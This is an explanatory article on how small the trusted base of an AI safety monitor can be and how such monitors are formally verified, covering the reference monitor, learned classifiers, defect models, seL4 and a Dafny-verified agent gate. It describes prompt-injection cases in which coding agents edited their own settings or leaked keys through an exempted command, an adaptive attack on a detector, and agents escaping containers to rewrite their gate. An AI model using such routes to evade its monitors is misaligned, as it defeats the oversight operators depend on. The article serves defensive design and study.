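# Trusted computing base size and formal verification of AI safety monitors

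## What a trusted computing base is and where a safety monitor sits in it

A trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and data whose failure could break a stated security policy. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have tried since the 1970s to keep this set small enough to check completely. AI developers now face a similar problem with safety monitors, which are components that inspect an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions and can block or flag them. Anyone who relies on a monitor needs to know what it depends on and how to check that it works. The most demanding way to check is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that, for every possible input, a program meets a precise written specification of what it must do.

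Which components belong to the trusted computing base depends on the policy, so the size of the base cannot be determined until the policy is stated. Consider a web server that runs a shop for many customers on an ordinary operating system. If the policy is that no program may read another user's files on the machine, the server is outside the base, because the operating system confines it and an attacker who takes it over gains only the server's own privileges. If the policy is that no customer may see another customer's orders, the server is inside the base, because it is the part that tells customers apart.

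A "trusted" part of a system is one that people rely on, so it can do damage. A part is "trustworthy" if there is good evidence that this reliance is justified. Everyone who runs an operating system trusts it, but the steady supply of security patches suggests that few operating systems are trustworthy. Shrinking the trusted computing base reduces how much people have to trust, and verification is a way to make what remains trustworthy.

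An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop to finish a task for a user. Its operator might set two rules. The first is that the agent may read files in one folder, call three listed tools, and do nothing else. This is a boundary rule, because it concerns actions and their arguments. The second is that the agent must not help anyone with weapons, which is a content rule because it concerns what a text means or enables.

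These two rules give the same agent very different trusted computing bases. A short program can enforce the boundary rule by comparing file paths and tool names with a list. The base for that rule contains the program, the list, the part of the operating system that resolves file paths (a link inside the folder can point to a file outside it), the sandbox that leaves the agent no other way out, and the hardware underneath. It doesn't include the language model, because a request for a forbidden file fails whatever the model outputs. The base for the content rule includes whatever determines that a paragraph of chemistry would help with a weapon. In practice, that is a neural network, either a separate classifier or the agent's own model, trained to refuse.

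The trusted computing base includes data as well as code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven attacks on agent systems. In two of them the weak point was a list, and the attacks would have worked even if the code that consulted the lists had been flawless. Both began with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. In one, the attacker got Amp, a coding agent from the company Sourcegraph, to edit its own settings file and add malicious commands to the list of those that run automatically. The other targeted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose list of commands exempt from human approval mistakenly included `ping`, a network utility. The agent read secret keys from a file and passed them to `ping` as part of a web address, and the ordinary lookup of that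 address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

### Anderson's three requirements

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) set out the standard account of the properties a security check must have. A panel of experts wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that one of those people might be hostile and able to write and run arbitrary programs on the machine.

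Its central idea was the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of authorised uses. The list can take the form of a table with users and programs down the side, the things they might touch along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the comparing:

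- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

The mechanism must be tamper-proof because a check that an attacker can rewrite gives no protection. Amp failed this requirement. The mechanism must also always run, a requirement engineers now call complete mediation. Anderson drew a consequence from it that designers still sometimes overlook. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, which enlarges the trusted computing base, so that program must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

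The monitor must be small enough for someone to establish that it works correctly in all cases, because the system's security depends on it. Anderson argued that without this assurance, nobody has a basis for certifying the system as secure.

The study applied these tests to a real machine, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write anything outside that area, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Penetration exercises had also succeeded against it, so it was not tamper-proof.

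Anderson doubted that a system could be made secure by repeatedly attacking it and repairing whatever broke, as the Air Force's "tiger teams" already did. The result depends on who is on the team, and if the team finds nothing, the security of the system is still unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explain that security differs from other software qualities because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement. Somebody notices when a payroll program prints the wrong total, but ordinary use will not expose an unwanted path to a secret file, because ordinary users do not try improper paths. Somebody therefore has to inspect the protection mechanism line by line, which is feasible only for a small and simple design. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible."

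Checking a program completely becomes much harder as the program grows. A program with 10 independent yes-or-no branches has 1,024 possible paths, and a tester can try them all. A program with 300 such branches, which is not a large program, has about 10^90. A proof can cover many paths in one step, which is its great advantage over testing, but the person writing it still has to describe what each part does and how the parts interact. Defect counts from real software are also relevant to the preference for small mechanisms, but this argument does not depend on them.

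Fifty years later, *Kairos* (2026), a design for confining AI agents, adopts the three requirements almost unchanged. Its trusted computing base is the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. The agent, its model, tools and memory, and any processes it starts are all outside the base, and the design allows for the agent being fully adversarial. Every effect on the outside world has to go through the monitor on a small, fixed set of channels, and no effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it.

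These guarantees are robust because they hold however the monitor decides, but they ensure only that it makes a decision, not that the decision is a good one. They also assume that no other channels exist, that the host and monitor are correct, and that the company serving the model does not collude with the attacker. For the folder-and-tools agent, a design like this provides most of what is needed to enforce the boundary rule. For the weapons rule, it delivers the text to a checkpoint, where something still has to judge it.

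### The main kinds of safety monitor

The simplest monitor is a rule-based gate, ordinary code that allows or refuses an action by explicit rules. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss one example, Progent, a small language for specifying which tool calls are allowed, under what conditions, and what should happen when the gate refuses one. On agent-security benchmarks, Progent greatly reduced the rate of successful attacks, in one case from 41.2% to 2.2%. People can write Progent policies by hand, in which case the guarantees are deterministic. A language model can also generate policies to suit the task, but the gate then enforces whatever the model wrote, so the model is again part of the trusted computing base.

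A learned classifier is a monitor whose decision comes from a trained neural network. LlamaGuard, a well-known example, screens the text going into and out of a language model. Other classifiers check internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, for patterns that accompany harmful content. Both kinds usually output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor blocks. Such scores are awkward to combine with older rule-based monitors. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) starts from a reference monitor that checks each tool call before the tool runs, and points out that deterministic rule systems can use a noisy judgement only if someone imposes an ad hoc threshold on it.

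Two numbers describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If a classifier passes 6 of 200 requests for help with weapons and flags 50 of 10,000 harmless requests, its miss rate is 3% and its false alarm rate is 0.5%. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Both rates are measured on a particular set of cases, so they may not hold for an attacker who sends different ones.

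The remaining common design uses a language model as a reviewer. The model reads a proposed action or a whole transcript, together with a written policy, and gives a verdict. ShieldAgent, another system that Christodorescu and colleagues cover, is an elaborate version of this design. It extracts rules from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, retrieves those relevant to the action, and runs formal checks against them. Its last step is a probabilistic decision, so the monitor as a whole is not formally verified, even though it includes formal checks.

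Reviewers are also hard to make tamper-proof. A defence called DataSentinel gives a second language model a secret key, tells it to repeat the key, and adds the suspicious text. If the model doesn't return the key, the text probably contained instructions that hijacked it. DataSentinel was nearly perfect against existing attacks. But the key, the instruction and the attacker's text are all in the same input, so an adaptive attack, one tailored to the defence, can make the model return the key and also carry out the planted task, which counts as tampering by Anderson's standard.

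The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats probabilistic monitoring as a middle ground between no verification and deterministic enforcement, which gives high assurance but scales badly. It suggests using probabilistic monitors for early warning and reserving hard blocks for violations that are both severe and certain. This sounds sensible, but the survey found no study in its corpus that compares the trade-offs of probabilistic monitoring and hard enforcement on the same tasks.

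System designers disagree about whether learned components belong in the trusted computing base. *AgentKernel* (2026) includes its language-model classifiers, while *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) leaves classifiers out. Wherever designers draw the boundary, a classifier is in the base for a policy if a wrong verdict from it can break that policy.

### The probabilistic trusted computing base

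Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this dependence breaks the traditional way of building secure systems. Their example is the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. It works every time, so other defences can build on it. In agent systems, they say, a language model has taken over that foundational role. They liken this to building a memory defence on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability.

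They give three reasons why this matters. First, a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and how fast the risk grows over repeated attempts is a separate calculation. Second, engineers can prove that some traditional mechanisms always enforce a policy correctly, but no one can prove this for a language model. Third, language models compute with continuous quantities rather than a discrete instruction set, which lets attackers use search and optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

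"Probabilistic" is a slightly misleading word for the problem. The paper points to sampling, the random choice among possible next words that makes a model answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. But an operator can switch sampling off, and many classifiers never sample, so they always give the same text the same score. Even then, nobody can say in advance which inputs fall in the failing 1%, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly against a deterministic classifier. The no-execute bit, unlike the classifier, comes with an exact statement of what it prevents, though that statement can be narrow. The paper notes that this kind of memory protection does not stop attacks that stitch together code already on the machine.

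The paper also departs from the usual definition of a trusted computing base by describing it as a component or assumption that the attacker cannot influence. Taken literally, this would exclude any model that reads web pages written by strangers. Under the usual definition, which is based on failure, the model is in the base whenever a policy depends on it. The complaint is then simply that the policy depends on a component that the attacker can influence.

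Ordinary code can check the folder-and-tools rule without the model, which partly answers the complaint. But somebody still has to choose the folder and the tools, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the right permissions for an agent change with each request. A user who asks an agent to comment on a particular bug report has implicitly granted it write access to one text box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same report, the agent should lose that access. When a model infers the permissions from the user's words, a learned component is choosing the policy that the gate enforces.

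No such answer is in sight for the weapons rule. The paper generally advises bringing in deterministic information from outside the model. It cites SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. It is hard to see what equivalent signal would show whether a chemistry answer helps someone build a weapon. The paper calls building provable defences on a probabilistic base a challenging and perhaps impossible task, and lists it among its long-term research questions. Anderson's remedy was to shrink the trusted part until somebody could check all of it. Shrinking the program does little for a classifier, because the code that runs a neural network can already be short. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, which are also part of the trusted base. Anyone building a safety monitor therefore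 has to work out how much of the policy a small, verified gate can enforce, and what evidence could justify relying on a learned component for the rest.

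## How the amount of trusted code relates to exploitable defects

Anderson wanted monitors to be small so that somebody could check all of the code. Size also matters when nobody has checked all of it, as is usual, because longer programs tend to contain more mistakes and an attacker may need only one.

A residual defect is a fault that remains after development, review and testing. Many residual defects have nothing to do with security, but an attacker can use some of them to break the policy. A simple model estimates how many:

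*expected exploitable defects = lines of code × defects per line × share of defects that are exploitable*

If λ is this expected number and defects occur independently, the chance that the code contains at least one exploitable defect is 1 − exp(−λ).

Suppose, for illustration, that code has 0.5 defects per thousand lines and that 1% of defects are exploitable. A trusted computing base of 10,000 lines would have 5 defects, of which 0.05 would be exploitable on average, so the chance of at least one exploitable defect would be about 5%. A trusted computing base of a million lines would have 500 defects, of which 5 would be exploitable on average, and the chance would be over 99%.

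The benefit of removing code depends on how much there is to begin with. Halving the 10,000-line base also halves the risk, to about 2.5%, but halving the million-line base only lowers it to 92%. At these rates, a team that wants the risk below 5% has to cut the whole base to roughly 10,000 lines.

The model assumes that defects occur independently, so it somewhat overestimates the chance of at least one defect. Real defects cluster, for instance because a programmer repeats the same mistake, and clustering lowers that chance for the same expected number of defects.

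### Measured defect densities

Published defect densities differ by a factor of more than twenty. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites Hatton's estimate of 6 faults per thousand lines on average and 0.5 to 1 in the best case, and an estimate of 1 to 3 by Mohagheghi and colleagues. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) still uses 1 to 3 as a rule of thumb, but acknowledges that code may have improved over the past 20 years.

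Coverity, whose software scans source code for common kinds of error, has reported lower figures. Its 2008 survey of 55 million lines of open-source code found 0.25 errors per thousand lines, down from 0.3 two years earlier, according to ITPro's *Fall in open source errors boosts security*. A later Coverity study covered 850 million lines from more than 300 projects, and Route Fifty's *Linux leads in open-source quality, but risky defects lurk* (2013) reports that Linux consistently had fewer than one error per thousand lines.

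These numbers do not all measure the same thing. A scanner finds errors that follow a recognisable pattern, such as memory that a program never releases. It will usually miss a gate that compares the wrong field of a request, because nothing about that code looks broken. Coverity's figures therefore probably understate the total number of defects.

The share of defects that are exploitable is harder to establish. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, which uses data from five versions of Windows and two of Red Hat Linux, treats vulnerability density and defect density as separate quantities. Calculating the exploitable share from them requires the total number of defects, including those nobody has found.

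Figures from Biggs and colleagues allow a rough check of the assumed 1%. At 0.5 defects per thousand lines, they expect about 13,000 bugs in a Linux kernel of 26 million lines. The public catalogue listed 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities by late 2017, or 0.9% of 13,000. The two percentages are close partly by luck. The 115 exclude less severe and undiscovered flaws, and they come from nearly two decades of Linux versions, whereas the 13,000 is an estimate for a single version.

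### How a smaller kernel would have affected Linux vulnerabilities

The model counts defects without weighting them by what each one lets an attacker do. What an attacker can do with a defect depends heavily on how engineers divide up the operating system. The kernel is the part that runs with full control of the hardware. In Linux, Windows and macOS, it includes device drivers, file systems and network code, so a flaw in any of these can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel contains only basic functions, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between them. Everything else runs as ordinary programs with limited privileges.

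Biggs and colleagues estimated how much difference this would have made to the 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities, those with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. They imagined a system with all of Linux's functions, built on seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines with a machine-checked proof of correctness. On it they placed an imaginary security-critical application that had no bugs of its own and needed a network connection, file storage and a display. For each vulnerability, two of the researchers independently judged the worst it could do to this application, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little information to classify, leaving 112.

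| Effect on the application under the microkernel design | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No harm, even if the microkernel is unverified | 33 | 29% |
| No harm, provided that the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Loss of one service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| Some data exposed or altered | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement over Linux | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first row, in a driver for wireless USB devices, could give an attacker control of the Linux kernel. In the microkernel design, the attacker would control only the driver. A flaw in the last row, in a phone's touchscreen driver, let an attacker rewrite software that runs before the kernel starts, so no kernel design could have helped.

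The study found that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. For a safety monitor, this figure overstates the benefit, because it includes the 43 cases in which an attacker could still expose or alter data. A gate has failed if an attacker can change its list of permitted tools, even if the rest of the machine remains secure. The 40% of vulnerabilities that the design eliminates is a safer figure, with a reported statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. Isolating components from each other accounts for most of that 40%, and verification accounts for 11 percentage points of it.

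The study also relies on judgement about a system nobody had built. It could not count the new flaws that engineers would introduce while rebuilding Linux's functions. It also assumes an application designed to distrust the services it uses, and the researchers admit that most current applications are not designed this way. Heiser also helped create seL4. The result is good evidence that isolation limits the damage from known flaws, but the exact percentages deserve less confidence.

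### Counting the code beneath a gate

The same reasoning applies to the folder-and-tools agent, whose rule-based gate checks file paths and tool names. The gate's trusted computing base includes its own code, assumed here to be 500 lines, and the platform it runs on. Published line counts allow a rough comparison of two platforms.

The first is seL4 with LionsOS, an operating system built on it. Heiser puts seL4 at 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, count about 3,100 lines of trusted LionsOS code in a point-of-sale terminal, plus 66,000 lines of library code that cannot break the isolation between components. A gate would need somewhat different components, but the terminal gives an idea of the scale. The agent could run in a virtual machine with its own copy of Linux, which would stay outside the trusted computing base because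 seL4 confines it.

The second platform is Linux with Python. The technology blogger sk ran four counting tools on a June 2026 version of the kernel (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). The kernel had 43.2 million lines, of which about 32.4 million were code rather than comments, blank lines or other material. A Python gate also needs an interpreter, and the standard one, CPython, reached 2.9 million lines in 2026 (Ulbrych, 2026, *CPython*).

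| Lines of code | seL4 and LionsOS | Linux and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Gate (assumed) | 500 | 500 |
| Kernel | 10,000–12,000 | 32.4 million |
| Other system code or language runtime | 3,100 | 2.9 million |
| Total | about 14,000–16,000 | about 35 million |

On Linux, the gate makes up about 0.001% of the trusted code, so proving every line of it correct would leave nearly all of that code unverified. Moon and Varshney (2026) did something close to this in *Containment Verification*. They verified a small framework through which AI agents act, then compiled the verified code to Python. They state that their guarantee does not cover bugs in the Python runtime, operating system, sandbox or hardware, and they recommend a separate sandbox to limit the damage from such bugs.

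The table overstates the Linux base, because no machine runs all of Linux. According to sk, most of the kernel's growth comes from drivers, many of which load only when the matching hardware is present. The driver for AMD graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines. If a server uses only 5% of the kernel's code and 10% of CPython, the base still has about 1.9 million lines, more than a hundred times as many as the microkernel version. With the defect values assumed earlier, the chance of at least one exploitable defect is about 7% for the microkernel version and over 99.9% for the reduced Linux version.

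The microkernel figure can also be too low. LionsOS treats its network file system as untrusted because a fault there cannot spread to other components. But if the gate relies on that code to work out which folder a path leads to, a fault in it breaks the folder rule. The file system and the network code beneath it would then add about 62,000 lines to the trusted computing base. An operator can avoid this by giving the agent a separate disk that contains only the permitted folder, so that no path leads anywhere else.

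Language libraries can also be easy to overlook. *safeL4* (2026) describes a microkernel of 11,688 lines in Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe", which make up 15.1% of the kernel. When the developers measured the code in the finished system, Rust's standard libraries accounted for a large part of the trusted portion.

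### Weaknesses of the size argument

Defect density varies with the language, the age of the code and the difficulty of the task, so a short program can have more defects than a longer one. Biggs and colleagues expect kernel code, including microkernels, to have a higher density than most code because it is so complex. But the two platforms differ so much in size that the microkernel version would have fewer defects even if its density were much higher. At Hatton's average of 6 defects per thousand lines, it would have about 90, while the reduced Linux version would have about 475 at Coverity's 0.25. For two gates of 500 and 1,500 lines, the same difference in density would easily outweigh the difference in size, so line count would be a poor guide to which is safer.

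Developers can also shrink a trusted base without removing functions that its users need. Heiser and colleagues compare drivers for the network hardware of one small computer. Linux's driver has 10,678 lines and LionsOS's has 397, or about 760 with the separate components that share the device between programs. However, general-purpose drivers may support features that the smaller ones leave out.

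Line counts also don't measure exposure. An attacker cannot use a defect in code that never runs, and a defect in the code that reads the agent's requests is more dangerous than one in the code that sets the clock. A better estimate would count only the code that an attacker can reach and give the most exposed parts a higher exploitable share. This may not lower the estimate for the Linux version much, because an agent that can run programs on the same machine as its gate can call many of the kernel's functions directly. Moving the gate to a separate machine reduces the exposure without changing the line count. A small kernel does not guarantee safety either. Heiser notes that critical vulnerabilities have been found in the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

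The most serious objection is that a short program can enforce the wrong rule, as happened with Claude Code's exemption for `ping`. Heiser makes the same point about proofs, which show that a program matches its specification but cannot show that the specification captures everything people expect of the program. Cutting code can make the rule worse if a developer shortens a gate by dropping the check for links that lead outside the permitted folder.

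We can represent this with a separate term in the model. If *r* is the chance that the rule itself is wrong, independent of coding defects, the chance that the gate has an exploitable weakness is 1 − (1 − *r*) × exp(−λ). With *r* assumed to be 10% and λ at 0.05, this is about 14%. Removing every coding defect lowers it only to 10%. A small gate makes it easier for a reviewer to read the whole rule and notice a mistake, but someone still has to review it.

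### How AI vulnerability discovery changes the risk

An attacker has to find a defect before exploiting it. Large code bases have had some protection because skilled people needed a long time to search millions of lines. AI tools are making the search faster. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, lists the use of AI to identify vulnerabilities among the new risks.

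One example is Copy Fail, a flaw that entered the Linux kernel in 2017 and affected most kinds of Linux. It let attackers gain full administrative control of affected systems, according to *A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years*, a notice from Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, working with a team that used AI-assisted analysis. Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as actively exploited on 1 May 2026, the day after the university published its notice.

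Copy Fail survived about nine years of review and use in one of the most widely examined programs, so age and popularity are weak evidence that code is free of serious defects. An attacker could use the flaw to escape from a container, a common kind of sandbox on Linux. An agent that escaped this way could rewrite a gate running on the same kernel, even if the gate's own code had been proved correct.

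It is less certain how much easier the search has become. *Copy Fail*, by the IT services company Thrive, says the AI scan took about an hour and that finding such a flaw used to take months of expert work. The hour may not include the time people spent deciding where to look and checking the result, and one success is not enough to establish how many searches found nothing.

Under this model, making defects easier to find matters more for a large base. The expected number of defects an attacker can use is the expected number of exploitable defects times the chance that the attacker finds any given one before the operator repairs it. If better tools raise this chance from 2% to 40%, which is again an assumption, the chance that an attacker finds at least one usable defect rises from about 10% to 86% for the million-line base in the first example, and from 0.1% to 2% for the 10,000-line base.

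Defenders can use the same tools and can also repair what they find, though repairs protect only the operators who install them. In a small base that rarely changes, defenders might eventually find nearly everything the tools can detect. Biggs and colleagues report that the family of microkernels that includes seL4 grew from 6,000 to 9,000 lines in 20 years. Linux keeps adding code to search. By sk's count, it grew by about 563,000 lines, including comments and blanks, between version 7.1 and the first test version of 7.2. Even if only three quarters of that is code, the rates assumed earlier imply about 200 new defects in one development cycle, two of them exploitable.

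The attacker may be the agent that the gate is supposed to control. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth in cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities, and formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. If an agent is good at finding vulnerabilities and shares a Linux kernel with its gate, the gate's security depends partly on the agent not finding, or not using, another flaw like Copy Fail.

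## How a small monitor is proved correct and what the proof costs

An agent can try to break the kernel beneath its gate, or it can send the gate a request that the programmer did not foresee. A proof of the gate's own code deals with unforeseen requests. The proof has to cover every possible sequence of requests, and there are infinitely many, so proof engineers reduce the problem to what can happen in a single step.

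Moon and Varshney did this for a gate with nearly the same rules as the one for the folder-and-tools agent. Their policy lets an agent read files under one folder and call the tools on a list, and it limits the number of steps the agent can take.

### Proving that the rules always hold

The engineer starts by writing the policy as a condition on one step. The condition involves the gate's state before the step (*s*), the action that the AI requests (*a*), the event that the gate causes in the outside world (*e*) and the gate's state afterwards (*s′*). For the example agent, a step satisfies the policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) in any of these cases:

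- *e* reads a file whose path is inside the permitted folder.
- *e* calls one of the three listed tools.
- *e* has no outside effect, because the gate refused the request.

The condition restricts events, not requests. The AI can request the deletion of every file on the machine, and the policy still holds as long as the gate blocks the request.

The engineer then has to describe the AI. The proof treats it as a source of arbitrary actions, an approach verification researchers call havoc semantics. Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. They represented the AI as a procedure that returns an action but has no body. Because the verifier has no code to analyse, it accepts the proof only if the gate obeys the policy for every action the procedure could return.

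The proof holds for every sequence of actions a model could produce, so it covers a model hijacked by prompt injection as well as one that follows its instructions. It also covers models with random outputs, since any random run produces one of those sequences. The operator can replace the model with a more capable one without redoing the proof. However, the guarantee covers only requests that arrive as one of the action types defined by the gate's interface.

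The engineer uses induction to cover sequences of any length. Suppose the agent may take at most 50 steps. The count starts at 0, which is within the limit. Assume the count is within the limit before some step. If it is below 50, the gate may act and add one, which gives at most 50. If it is 50, the gate refuses and the count stays the same. The count therefore never exceeds 50, however long the agent runs and whatever it requests.

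An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Finding a suitable one is often the hardest part, because knowing that the policy held before a step may not be enough to prove that it holds afterwards. For example, a programmer might make the gate faster by storing the names of tools it has already approved and letting those through without checking the list. Knowing that every past call was to a listed tool does not prove that the next one will be, because an unlisted name might have entered the store some other way. The engineer has to add a second condition, that every stored name is on the list, and prove that each step preserves that too.

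Invariants also allow a proof to start from a system that already holds data. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, includes a machine-checked guarantee about the agent's actions that holds whether the agent starts with an empty memory or with any memory that satisfies the invariant. An operator who restarts an agent with last month's memory needs the guarantee to cover the second case.

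### Proving that the program follows the model

The argument so far concerns a simplified model of the gate. The real program has loops, data structures and error handling, and the engineer must show that it never does anything the model forbids. This part of the proof is called refinement. It needs a rule for matching the program's states to the model's states, and another for matching their events. Moon and Varshney then require three facts:

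1. The program and the model start in matching states.
2. If their states match and the program takes a step, the model can take a step for the same action that causes a matching event and leaves the states matching again.
3. If the model's step satisfies the model's policy, the program's matching step satisfies the program's policy.

The last requirement is needed because the two policies may describe the same thing differently. For example, the model might represent a path as a sequence of folder names, while the program stores it as a string of characters.

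Refinement requires the model to allow everything the program does, but it doesn't require the program to do everything the model allows. A gate that refuses every request therefore meets this requirement and is safe, but it is useless. Moon and Varshney tested the finished gate on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

By the soundness theorem, if the model satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions and the program refines the model, then every run of the program satisfies the program's policy at every step, whatever the AI does. In any run, the starting states match and refinement supplies a matching model step for each program step, so the whole run has a counterpart in the model with the same actions. Each step of that counterpart satisfies the model's policy because the model is safe for all sequences. The third requirement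 then implies that each step of the program satisfies the program's policy. Dafny checked this argument too.

The theorem applies to a deployed agent only if every action passes through the monitor (complete mediation) and the model represents every outside effect as an event. Dafny must also translate the verified code into Python correctly, which is one of several assumptions that the proof does not verify.

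### A verified agent framework

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A developer describes an agent as a set of components joined by labelled arrows, and PocketFlow follows the arrows to run one component after another. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop at their core. The version Moon and Varshney verified has four types of action.

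Moon and Varshney used language models to produce most of the formal work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the formal model and the proof, then repaired the proof when Dafny rejected it. A language model that has read the code may write a specification that merely describes it, so that the proof succeeds even if the code is unsafe. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template of typical properties, but not the code. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier.

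Each specification also had to pass three quality checks. Dafny had to be able to read it within 30 seconds. The proof then had to fail when the pipeline removed most of the invariant and emptied the supporting arguments, and also when a language model inserted a plausible mistake in it. If a proof still succeeds after either change, the specification probably requires very little.

Moon and Varshney tested the pipeline on two agents, one that read files and one that looked up documents before answering questions. They ran it on each agent with and without the information barrier, four runs in all. Every route through both agents passed the three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking one route took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens because the model also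 read the code.

One of those successful proofs, for the document agent, was nearly worthless. The agent keeps a record of the documents it has read and compares each new one with a list of permitted documents. The template had places for file reads and tool calls but none for documents. With the barrier in place, the language model used the template's record of tool calls to represent documents. Requiring every recorded tool call to be on the list therefore ensured that every document was permitted, though this was an odd way to express the rule.

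Without the barrier, the language model left the record of tool calls empty because documents are not tool calls. Dafny then proved that every recorded tool call was on the list, which was true because there were none. Nothing in that condition restricted which documents the agent could read.

All three quality checks missed this because they damaged the part of the proof that covers things such as the step count, while the empty condition was in a different part. The proof failed in each check, as it should. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one situation the agent can reach. Another option is to damage the gate instead of the proof. If someone removed the comparison with the list of permitted documents and the proof still succeeded, that would show the specification is too weak.

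For the file-reading policy, the theorem requires every recorded path to start with the name of the permitted folder. If that folder is `/work` and the path is plain text, `/work/../keys` satisfies the condition, although the two dots lead back out of the folder. So does `/work-private/keys`, which is in a different folder. The theorem ensures that reads stay inside the folder only if other code first converts each path to a standard form and the comparison matches whole folder names. The theorem also treats the folder, the tool list and the step limit as constants, so it does not cover an attack like the one on Amp, in which the agent edited its own settings.

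These weaknesses are easy to repair, and Moon and Varshney deserve credit for reporting the empty condition in detail. Their result shows that a team can, with modest effort, prove a small agent framework correct no matter what the AI does. The framework has only two agents and four types of action, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would work on a large commercial framework.

### The cost of proof by hand

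The original proof of the seL4 microkernel shows how much effort this kind of work used to take. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof by refinement that about 8,700 lines of C code follow an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. The proof and its supporting libraries came to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The work took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

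A follow-up paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), extended the chain in both directions. It linked the C code to the compiled machine code and the abstract specification to security properties, and it included a proof that the kernel correctly enforces its access rules. A gate that depends on seL4 to keep the agent out of the gate's memory relies on this kind of proof.

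News reports sometimes misstate the effort a proof takes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* says that seL4 reportedly took twenty years to prove. This seems to confuse person-years with calendar years, since a team shared the work and finished in far less time.

At seL4's overall rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a 500-line gate would take a little over one person-year, and verifying Linux's 32.4 million lines would take about 74,000. This is a crude extrapolation, because a gate is simpler than a kernel and large programs have more interactions to reason about. But it explains why "small enough to verify" used to mean something like 10,000 lines, and why few organisations verified even that much.

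### How AI changes the cost

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a separate program checks the result. A model can make mistakes or invent a false argument, but a sound proof checker will reject any invalid proof. The model is therefore outside the trusted computing base, as long as it does not influence which statement is to be proved.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026), from the company Runtime Verification, reports an early test of this arrangement. The team translated production code from Rust into Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The paper discusses two theorems in detail, both about a short function that decides how far a cryptographic procedure should shrink a problem in each round. One states that the function's result never exceeds a set maximum, and the other that it never exceeds the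 distance left to the target size. An AI system called Aleph proved both in February 2026.

Klaus and colleagues found that AI systems reliably handled case distinctions, simple arithmetic and routine steps, but that people still had to find loop invariants, prove some specialised algebra and choose what to assume about outside components. They acknowledge that two theorems and some informal experiments are a small sample.

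Their example also shows how easily a reader can overestimate what has been proved. The theorem about the target distance covers only calls in which no further input is waiting, but the English description omits this restriction. The result appears to hold in the other cases too, because the function then takes the smaller of two distances, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Both theorems would also hold for a function that always returned zero and so never shrank the problem.

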